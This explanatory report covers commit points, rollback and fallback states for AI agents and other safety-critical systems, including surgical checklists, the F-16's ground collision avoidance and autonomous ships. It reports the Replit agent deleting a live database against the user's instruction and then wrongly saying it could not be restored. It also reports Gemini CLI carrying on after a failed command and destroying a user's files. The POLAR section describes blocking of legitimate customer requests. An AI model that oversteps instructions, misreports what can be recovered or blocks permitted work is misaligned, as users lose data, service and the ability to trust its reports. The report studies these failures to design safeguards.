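Waiting is safe only for a short time. *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023) explains that if the coordinator fails, the database may be unable to release its locks until the coordinator recovers, which holds up other work. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) replace the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators, of which any F can fail without stopping the transaction. If each coordinator is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time and they fail independently, using three instead of one cuts the chance of a stall from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. However, the machines must exchange more messages.

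### Sagas

Locking records for a few milliseconds is usually harmless, but locking them for the hour it takes to arrange a holiday can hold up other transactions. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a long transaction into a sequence of short ones that each commit separately. If a later step fails, the system runs a compensating action for each completed step to offset its effect, as a refund offsets a charge.

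A saga doesn't hold locks between steps, so other people can see and use the result of each step before the sequence has finished. Compensation also doesn't fully undo a step's effects. A customer who gets a refund has still been without the money for a few days, and a hotel that takes back a cancelled room may have turned away another guest in the meantime.

### Booking a trip

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the email cannot be unsent.

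Suppose each of the three reservations fails 5 percent of the time. If the agent sends the email first, about 14 percent of its emails (1 − 0.95³) will confirm a trip that then falls through. If it sends the email last, a failed reservation can't make the email false.

The same reasoning helps to order the reservations. If the agent books the hotel first, it will have to pay the hotel's fee on about 9 percent of trips because one of the other two reservations later fails. Booking the hotel third avoids this fee. The agent should start with the steps it can undo for free, then take those with a fee to undo, and finish with the irreversible step, sending the email, which is then the commitment point.

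Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than finishing or undoing it. Suppose an agent has booked a £400 room, which it can cancel for £50 until midnight. The airline's hold on the flight also expires at midnight, and another flight would cost £120 more. The agent can cancel the room and lose £50, or finish the booking and spend an extra £120 on a trip the traveller still wants. If it waits for instructions and nobody reads its message before midnight, the traveller owes £400 for a room they may have no way to reach. The half-finished booking is a safe state only until midnight, so an agent that pauses for approval needs to track when its reservations expire.

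### When the agent can't tell what happened

An agent may also not know whether an action has happened. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription, the payment goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it gives up, it may report that the renewal failed when it succeeded. Like a database that has voted to commit a transaction, it can't safely decide what to do without more information.

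*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault on 12 business tasks, running each trial with and without the fault. Without the fault, the agents completed 84 percent of trials. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered correctly in only 47 percent of the trials they had completed without the fault. Agents that just retried produced a duplicate action, such as a second payment, in 53 percent of trials. The main experiment used two small language models, but tests with commercial models showed the same gap.

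One remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service can ignore a repeat. On the three tasks where the service supported such keys, the agents recovered every time without duplicates. Six of the other services had no protection against duplicates, so the keys cut the overall duplicate rate only to 45 percent. When a service doesn't support keys, the agent should check whether the first action went through before trying again, if the service allows it.

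### Where five systems place the commitment point

Several research groups have built systems that control when an agent's actions become final. Atomix does this for tool calls in general. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that might leak secrets or damage files. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud services. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent called ACID-Agent. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be reversed before allowing it, and was tested on customer-service agents.

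| System | Commitment point | What approves it | What it holds back until then | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | End of a group of related actions | A check that earlier work on the same resources has finished, plus an optional custom check | Irreversible actions, and local changes that can wait | Cancels completed actions in reverse order |
| Cordon | End of the whole task | Rules applied to the task as a whole, and a person where the rules require one | File changes and outgoing actions | Discards them |
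| STRATUS | End of a repair attempt of up to 20 commands | A score for the health of the service | Nothing, since commands act on the live service | Restores the earlier state |
| ACID-Agent | End of each cycle of exploring data, running code and checking the result | Error checks and language-model assessments | Updates to the agent's workspace and memory | Discards the attempt and tries again, up to twice |
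| POLAR | Just before each action that changes something | A score for how fully the action can be reversed | The action itself | Has no recovery step, because it blocks doubtful actions |

Committing late leaves more time to find a mistake, but it also delays the result and gives the system more to keep track of.

### Holding actions until the end

In the travel example, Atomix lets the agent make the reservations immediately, because it needs real confirmations from the airline and the hotel. It puts the email in a queue and tells the agent that it has done so. If the booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and deletes the email.

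Atomix also has to deal with several agents working at once. One agent might cancel an order while another, working from an old copy, changes its delivery address. Atomix gives each group of actions a number, e, that marks its place in line. The group can commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e

for every resource r that it has read or changed. The frontier of a resource reaches e only once all earlier groups that use the resource have finished. If one of them has changed something the agent relied on, Atomix aborts the later group and the agent has to start again from current information.

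Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail customer-service tasks and made 30 percent of tool calls fail. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 percent) cleanly. With six alternatives, including sagas, it completed between 0 and 7 percent, but restarting from a saved checkpoint worked about as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30 (53 percent).

Atomix differed from checkpoints in a second test, which included 500 emails that the system should have stopped. Atomix sent none of them, while checkpoints sent 200 and sagas sent 400. Every method delivered all 500 emails that it should have sent, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking everything. Two other methods also stopped every bad email, but they needed more programming for each tool.

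Atomix depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, 300 of the 500 bad emails went out. Atomix adds only microseconds to each tool call. In a test with four agents competing for the same orders, it caused no measurable waiting, whereas locking the whole workflow delayed agents by an average of 112 milliseconds.

Cordon holds back more of what an agent does. It gives the agent a private copy of the files and queues outgoing messages until the task is finished. It also records which results came from which sources. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the message may contain information derived from the key. Cordon can stop the message because it checks the whole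 chain of steps.

The test suite paired nine kinds of existing defence, such as output filters, with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 cases. The existing defences stopped it in 14 cases, missed it in 26 and detected it too late in 5. Cordon stopped all 45. Each case used only one of the existing defences, so a combination would probably have stopped more than 14. Even if the cases were a random sample of real risks, Cordon's result would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 6 percent.

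When a person approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. That person made 45 approvals in 45 tasks, a rate that would create the same bottleneck as remote confirmation for driverless taxis if many agents sent requests at once. Excluding the waiting time, tasks were about a quarter faster than without Cordon, partly because it cut off some harmful runs early, a saving that ordinary tasks don't offer. On two benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents using Cordon scored as well as those without it.

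Cordon can undo file changes quickly because they exist only in the private copy. The median rollback took 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in all 15 trials. Two standard commands in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to files, left stray files behind and failed all 15 trials. A third, which also deletes untracked files, passed 12 of them.

### Committing in small steps

STRATUS can't work on a private copy, because it has to repair a service that people are using. It saves the state of the service, runs up to 20 commands and compares the severity of the problem before and after:

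severity = w1A + w2V + w3L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w1, w2 and w3 reflect their importance. STRATUS commits if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes the commands.

A change may have to make a service worse before it makes it better. In one example, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while part of the service is down, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state. An agent that aborted at the first sign of deterioration would have rejected both upgrades. But customers experience the service at severity 30 until the undo is complete, and restoring the machines doesn't recover any sales lost in the meantime.

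STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup area instead of deleting it.

With the language model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems and the best competing agent solved 6, a difference that could easily be chance. A comparison of versions of STRATUS is more persuasive: it solved only 2 problems with a single attempt, and 3 when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining retries with undoing, since a failed repair often makes the next one harder.

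STRATUS took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for its closest competitor, and cost 88 cents instead of 21. The version that retried without undoing first took 1,222 seconds. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved 9, but in eight problems it relied on the simulated fault disappearing when it restarted the affected program. A real misconfiguration would usually persist after a restart.

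ACID-Agent applies the same approach to data analysis, where the main danger is an early mistake that spoils later steps. One of its checks estimates how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence the agent has collected. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent may be guessing, so it has to try again.

Sun and colleagues compared ACID-Agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 104 data-analysis tasks. Using the same language model, ACID-Agent scored 74.6 percent and Claude Code 64.0. With a stronger model, the scores were closer, at 77.4 and 74.2. On one group of tasks, ACID-Agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when failed attempts could affect its memory and files, which supports the case for discarding them. ACID-Agent took more than twice as many coding steps as Claude Code, but the comparison doesn't include elapsed time. It also doesn't test actions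 outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending emails or making payments.

### Refusing what can't be reversed

Before an agent takes an action, POLAR looks for a way to reverse it. Its designers list which actions undo which others and how completely. A perfect reversal scores 1, an action with no reversal scores 0, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80. For example, an agent may be about to make a booking that can be cancelled for a fee. If the designers are 90 percent confident that the cancellation works and count the fee as a 10 percent loss, the cancellation scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and POLAR allows the booking. If they count the fee as a 20 percent loss, the cancellation scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks the booking.

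In the travel example, POLAR would block the confirmation email even after every reservation had succeeded, because a sent email cannot be undone. Another version of POLAR asks the user for permission, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable comparison for it.

POLAR was tested with six language models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 attempts in each combination. It improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, one small model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46, while a stronger model's fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for. Under the threshold rule for aborting, blocking makes sense only if the action is likely enough to be wrong, and an irreversible action may be what the customer wants.

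The gains may also have little to do with reversibility. A version of POLAR that blocked nearly every change improved the airline score by 0.087, slightly more than the full version's 0.080 in the same tests. Neither figure measures harm prevented, since nobody checked which of the blocked actions would have been harmful. POLAR makes no extra calls to a language model, so it should add little delay.

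### Two deletions in July 2025

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent not to make more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and it worked.

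The system lacked a barrier between the agent and the live data. Lemkin's instruction was only text for the language model to follow, and the agent still had the access to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The incident also shows that people shouldn't rely on an agent's account of what can be recovered.

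The same month, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who had asked it to move them to a new folder. According to Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name. Each file the agent moved therefore took that name and overwrote the one before.

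Checking that the folder existed, which would have taken one harmless command, would have saved the files. So would working on a copy, as Cordon does. Both accounts rely heavily on what the users published, although Replit confirmed the first.

### The limits of undoing

Few agent systems can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27, or 6 percent, expose any mechanism for rolling back decisions that depended on that information, while 269 deal with retrieving it. None reports how often recovery succeeds after the information has become corrupted, or what resources it requires. The survey covers stored information more than tool use in general, and its counts are estimates. However, it included a specific search for work on rollback, so it is unlikely to understate how common rollback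 is.

Evidence from everyday use is even scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) finds that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and that only one study covers agent applications in production.

Most mail servers and many web services can't vote yes and wait, so an agent can't make two of them act together or not at all. It can only make a mismatch less likely by choosing the right order. Suppose an agent has to make a payment, which fails 2 percent of the time, and send an email announcing it, which fails 0.1 percent of the time. If it sends the email first, about 2 percent of the time it will have announced a payment that then fails. If it pays first, it will be left with an unannounced payment only about 0.1 percent of the time, and it can probably send the email later.

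These systems also control only the actions that pass through them. An agent that can run its own programs may be able to contact a service directly, and then Atomix cannot queue the email and Cordon cannot inspect it.

Holding an action back is useful only if something then catches the mistake. Atomix checks whether the reservations have gone through, but without a further check it will confirm a trip to the wrong city. STRATUS may approve a repair that clears every alert but leaves customers with the wrong prices. Using a language model as the checker helps less if it misreads the request in the same way as the agent, as two sensors with a shared fault can both miss a danger.

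Finally, other people may act before the agent has undone its mistake. Atomix makes reservations immediately, so another traveller may find the hotel full and book elsewhere. Cancelling the room an hour later won't help them. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the recipient may have spent it before the agent asks for it back. Waiting longer before the commitment point gives the agent more time to check, but it also gives any action already taken more time to affect other people. The agent should therefore check as much as it can before making the first reservation.

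## Whether a design that works in one domain works in another

Software engineers borrowed commit and rollback from databases to make AI agents safer. A borrowed design has three parts, and some may carry over better than others. They are the general idea, such as handing control to a simple backup before it is too late; the engineering method, which is how to build and check a system that follows the idea; and the measured benefit, which is the harm the system has prevented in use.

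A design's idea, method and benefit can each carry over to a new domain, and each needs its own evidence. The idea carries over if engineers can describe the new problem in the same terms, and the method carries over if they can build and verify the new system. Showing that the benefit carries over requires comparing the harm in the new domain with and without the design. A drone maker could copy the F-16's ground collision system perfectly and still not know whether it prevents any drone crashes.

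### Five premises

The argument for copying a commitment point and a fallback into a new domain needs five premises:

1. The system can reach a safe state.
2. Engineers can calculate the commitment point.
3. The system can detect faults before that point.
4. False and missed aborts are about as costly, relative to each other, as they were in the old domain.
5. The people or machines that have to abort practise doing so.

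The second premise holds for an aircraft because engineers can measure its brakes and the runway. A software agent's commitment point depends instead on whether a hotel or bank will let it cancel, and either can change its rule.

The third premise can fail even if the monitor works as well as before, because a larger share of its alarms are false where faults are rarer. If 91 percent of its alarms are real in a domain where one run in 100 has a fault, only about 9 percent will be real in a domain where one run in 10,000 does.

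The fourth premise determines the threshold for aborting. Suppose engineers copy a 10 percent threshold from a domain where a missed abort is nine times as bad as a false one to a domain where it is 99 times as bad and the threshold should be 1 percent. At a 5 percent chance of a fault, the system will continue, although the expected harm from continuing is about five times that from aborting.

It is hard for strong premises to make up for a weak one. If each of the five had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time. The table applies the five premises to four systems.

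| Premise | Takeoff | Driverless car | Pacemaker | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable safe state | Yes: stopped on the runway, or flying and able to land | Usually, but a stopped car may block others | Not for every patient, since pacing must continue | Sometimes: a half-finished task may be safe only briefly |
| Calculable commitment point | Yes, V1 | Partly: other drivers are hard to predict | The third reset in 48 hours makes Safety Mode permanent | The designer chooses it, if the service can hold or undo actions |
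| Faults detectable in time | Engine failures yes, strange noises less so | Not always, as with closed lanes | Resets yes, but not whether the patient can tolerate the fallback | Not always, as with a lost confirmation |
| Costs of error | A late false abort can kill | A false abort blocks a road, a missed one can kill | Vary greatly between patients | Range from a retry to a lost database |
| Practice | Simulators, mostly for engine failures | Frequent single stops, few citywide rehearsals | Impossible in the patient, because the change is permanent | Cheap to test with simulated faults |

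Takeoff does best, so its record is a poor guide to how a similar design will do in other domains. A designer can still adapt the takeoff design to another domain by changing the parts that depend on a premise that fails there. Boston Scientific made this kind of change within a single domain when it stopped relying on Safety Mode for worn batteries and switched off wireless communication instead.

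### A checklist in eight hospitals

Pilots run through checklists before takeoff, and surgical teams now do something similar. The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in three pauses:

- Before anaesthesia, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body, and check for allergies and breathing problems.
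- Before the incision, everyone gives their name and role. The team confirms the patient and the operation again, discusses what might go wrong and checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed.
- Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments.

Each pause comes just before a mistake gets harder to correct. A team about to operate on the wrong knee can stop before the incision, and a missing sponge is easier to retrieve while the patient is still in the room.

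Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and Canada. They recorded outcomes for patients before the hospitals introduced it and for new patients in the same operating rooms afterwards. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

Many countries quickly introduced surgical safety checklists. Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) lists four that already had national programmes and quotes Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, as saying, "There should be no time wasted in introducing these checklists".

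### The same checklist across Ontario

The Canadian province of Ontario decided that, from July 2010, it would publish how often each hospital used a surgical safety checklist. Nearly all its hospitals adopted one within about two years. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this rollout to compare outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after adoption.

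| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Period measured afterwards | From the first week of use | Three to six months after adoption |
| Source for complications | Trained staff who followed each patient | Administrative records |

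Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist could still have had a modest benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise, which excludes a halving. If the observed fall was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations.

The 2009 study was much smaller, with about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. One hospital, where the complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent, also had a large effect on the overall rate. In the other seven hospitals together, the rate fell from about 10 to 7 percent. The improvement remained significant whichever hospital Haynes and colleagues left out.

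### Why the results differed

Ontario's patients were at lower risk on average because 61 percent of the operations there were day surgery, but this cannot explain most of the difference. Among patients admitted to hospital, the death rate was 1.71 percent before hospitals adopted the checklist, close to the 1.5 percent in the earlier study, and 1.58 percent afterward.

Staff may not have used the checklist properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but they were reporting on themselves. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes the doubts of Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but teams fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death fell by 77 percent for patients whose teams fully completed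 it and rose by 57 percent for patients whose teams did not complete it at all. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the patients in each group, since a team rushing to save someone may skip the checklist.

The hospitals in the 2009 study also had support from researchers, who told each one where its care was falling short, visited it and helped to train staff. Ontario did not require formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of educational programme. The benefit measured in the 2009 study may therefore have come from the whole package, of which the checklist is the easiest part to copy.

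Results from individual hospitals in 2009 support this only in part. At the hospital with the largest fall in complications, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. The checklist could plausibly have caused these changes. But another hospital was already taking all six tracked safety steps for 94 percent of its patients. That share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork, chance, or the staff's knowledge that they were part of a study could explain this fall.

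Selective publication may also have made the checklist look more effective than it is. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If just the six where complications fell had published their results, the checklist would have seemed to work very well.

Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. In that programme, infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but overall infections and deaths barely changed, so training does not guarantee a large benefit either. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies from 2009 to 2021. All compared periods or followed groups of patients, and none assigned the checklist at random, so other changes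 in the hospitals may have affected the results.

The checklist's benefit was thus hard to reproduce even within surgery, in a province with one of the original eight hospitals. Engineers who move a design between industries have less reason to expect the same results. The two main studies also did not count how often a pause led a team to stop or correct something, so they don't show whether the pauses work as chances to abort or help mainly by improving teamwork.

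### Ground collision avoidance beyond the F-16

Runtime assurance is the method behind the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Hobbs and colleagues list its uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, spacecraft and robot arms. The list is good evidence that the method carries over to other domains, but it does not show how many accidents the method has prevented there.

The method needs new calculations for each machine, because the recoverable set depends on how the machine moves and what its backup can do. For an aircraft pulling out of a dive at constant speed, the height lost is roughly

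height = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

Here v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity, γ the angle of the dive, and n the strength of the pull in multiples of g. At 250 m/s and 45 degrees, an F-16 pulling 5 g loses about 450 metres. An airliner limited to 2.5 g would lose about 1,140 metres, not counting the height lost while rolling level. Its system would have to take over much earlier, when the pilots might still be about to recover on their own. The 1.5-second limit that researchers measured with fighter pilots would not apply to airline crews.

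Other assumptions behind the F-16's design change for a small drone. If the drone can hover, it may be able to stop instead of pulling up. If no pilot is flying it, nobody will switch the system off after a false alarm, so the designer can put less weight on avoiding interference. But the F-16 detects danger using a stored terrain map, which may not show the trees, wires and cranes that small drones fly among, so the same method would miss many of the things a drone is likely to hit.

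Avoiding other aircraft is even harder. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres from the leader of its formation. The monitor has to track the position and speed of both aircraft, and the leader can turn, unlike terrain.

Most of the evidence that the system prevents crashes comes from the F-16, because the saves credited to the F-22's simpler version are few and disputed. Neither aircraft's record supports an estimate of how many crashes a similar system would prevent among airliners or drones, which hit the ground for different reasons and at different rates.

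### A fallback state for ships

Ships cannot reliably stay where they stop, so the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has had to adapt the idea of a fallback for them. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships that computers or people ashore can operate. IMO (2026) announced the code's adoption on 21 May. The code took effect on 1 July, but countries do not have to apply it.

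The code borrows the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which each system on the ship can work, and adds an "operational envelope" for the ship as a whole. A single fault therefore does not always require a fallback.

| Condition | What has happened | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | Continues |
| Degraded state | A system has left its own design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | Can continue |
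| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope | Follows a planned response and tries to return to the envelope |
| Beyond the fallback | The planned fallback no longer covers the situation | Follows a contingency plan |

A ship that loses one camera may be able to continue on radar and its other cameras. If it also loses its link to shore, it may have to enter a fallback state.

A driverless car's fallback usually ends with the car stopped, but a ship with its engines off keeps drifting. If it drifts at 1 m/s towards rocks 6 kilometres away, it will reach them in 100 minutes. In the open ocean, the same drift could be harmless for days. An anchor works only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds it, and an anchored ship can block a narrow channel.

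Designers therefore have to define fallback states for each ship, assess their risks and make them testable, because IMO does not prescribe one fallback for every ship. Depending on the risk, a ship may need several independent fallback states available at any time. It should be possible to drop the anchor remotely or automatically during a fallback, and the ship's power supply has to keep working. The ship's certificate comes with a record of what triggers each fallback and, if there are several, the order in which to use them.

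IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), from an association of the bodies that inspect and classify ships, describes how IACS members collected definitions from existing standards and rules before proposing new ones. In Republic of Korea and ICS's *Comments on document MSC 109/5* (2024), South Korea and a shipowners' association proposed coloured levels, with yellow for a fallback state and red for an "accident state". The adopted code uses contingency plans instead of an accident state. It also defines an "unsafe state", which includes a ship that is outside its envelope and has not entered a fallback.

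Some ambiguity remains because the code elsewhere describes a fallback state as operation "at a reduced performance level", which could also describe a degraded state. Two designers could therefore label the same condition differently, and only one of them would have to plan a fallback response for it.

The code's reliance on people is a more serious problem. Under the code, crew or remote operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions, and a human master must be responsible for every ship. One person may manage this for one ship, but a satellite failure could put 20 ships into fallback at once and leave their operators with a queue like the one in San Francisco. The code gives some protection, in that a failure at the control centre should not make any ship unsafe, and adding a second ship to a centre may require a review of its approval. However, the code doesn't limit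 the number of ships per operator.

Nobody can yet tell whether the code prevents accidents. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO planned to start developing an "experience-building phase" in December 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Even then, the evidence may be limited, because operators would need about 3,000 voyages without a serious accident to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one voyage in 1,000 ends in one. IMO could learn sooner by recording how often ships enter a fallback state, how long they stay there and whether they recover without help.

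### Whether industries should share standards

Supporters of common standards can argue that one industry should not have to repeat another's accidents to learn from them. IMO refers designers to IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, for both risk assessment and software. In its code, IMO also tells designers to consider events that affect several systems at once, so shipbuilders can plan for shared causes of failure before one leads to the loss of a ship.

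However, a standard may also spread its assumptions to domains where they are false. One such assumption is that a stopped machine is safe. This is true of a power press and usually true of a train, but it was false for the train that stopped in the Hokuriku Tunnel, and it can be false for a taxi in front of an ambulance or a ship near rocks. A certificate can make such an assumption harder to notice, because engineers may check that the machine stops without considering what happens next.

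Standards can avoid much of this by setting common questions and letting each domain answer them. Hawkins and colleagues offer reusable outlines for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One outline requires designers to argue separately that the system is safe inside its planned conditions and outside them. It leaves each domain to define "sufficiently safe", because laws, ethics and tolerance of risk differ. But their guidance considers one autonomous system at a time, so a designer could follow all of it and still miss a problem that appears only when a whole fleet needs help.

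Leaving the answers open also makes fallbacks harder for others to predict. If every ship has its own, the crew of a nearby ferry cannot know whether an autonomous ship in trouble will anchor, drift or turn away. Where others have to react to a fallback, a common signal or a small set of permitted manoeuvres may be more useful than choosing the best fallback for each vessel.

The more harm a design can do if it fails, the more evidence an industry needs before copying it. The surgical checklist is cheap, and each of the eight hospitals introduced it within a month. It was reasonable for hospitals to adopt it before the Ontario results, because they would lose little if it didn't help. A fallback that takes control of a machine can itself injure people, as the pacemakers' Safety Mode did. A manufacturer that copies such a fallback should try it on a few machines first and record every activation,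 including unnecessary ones.
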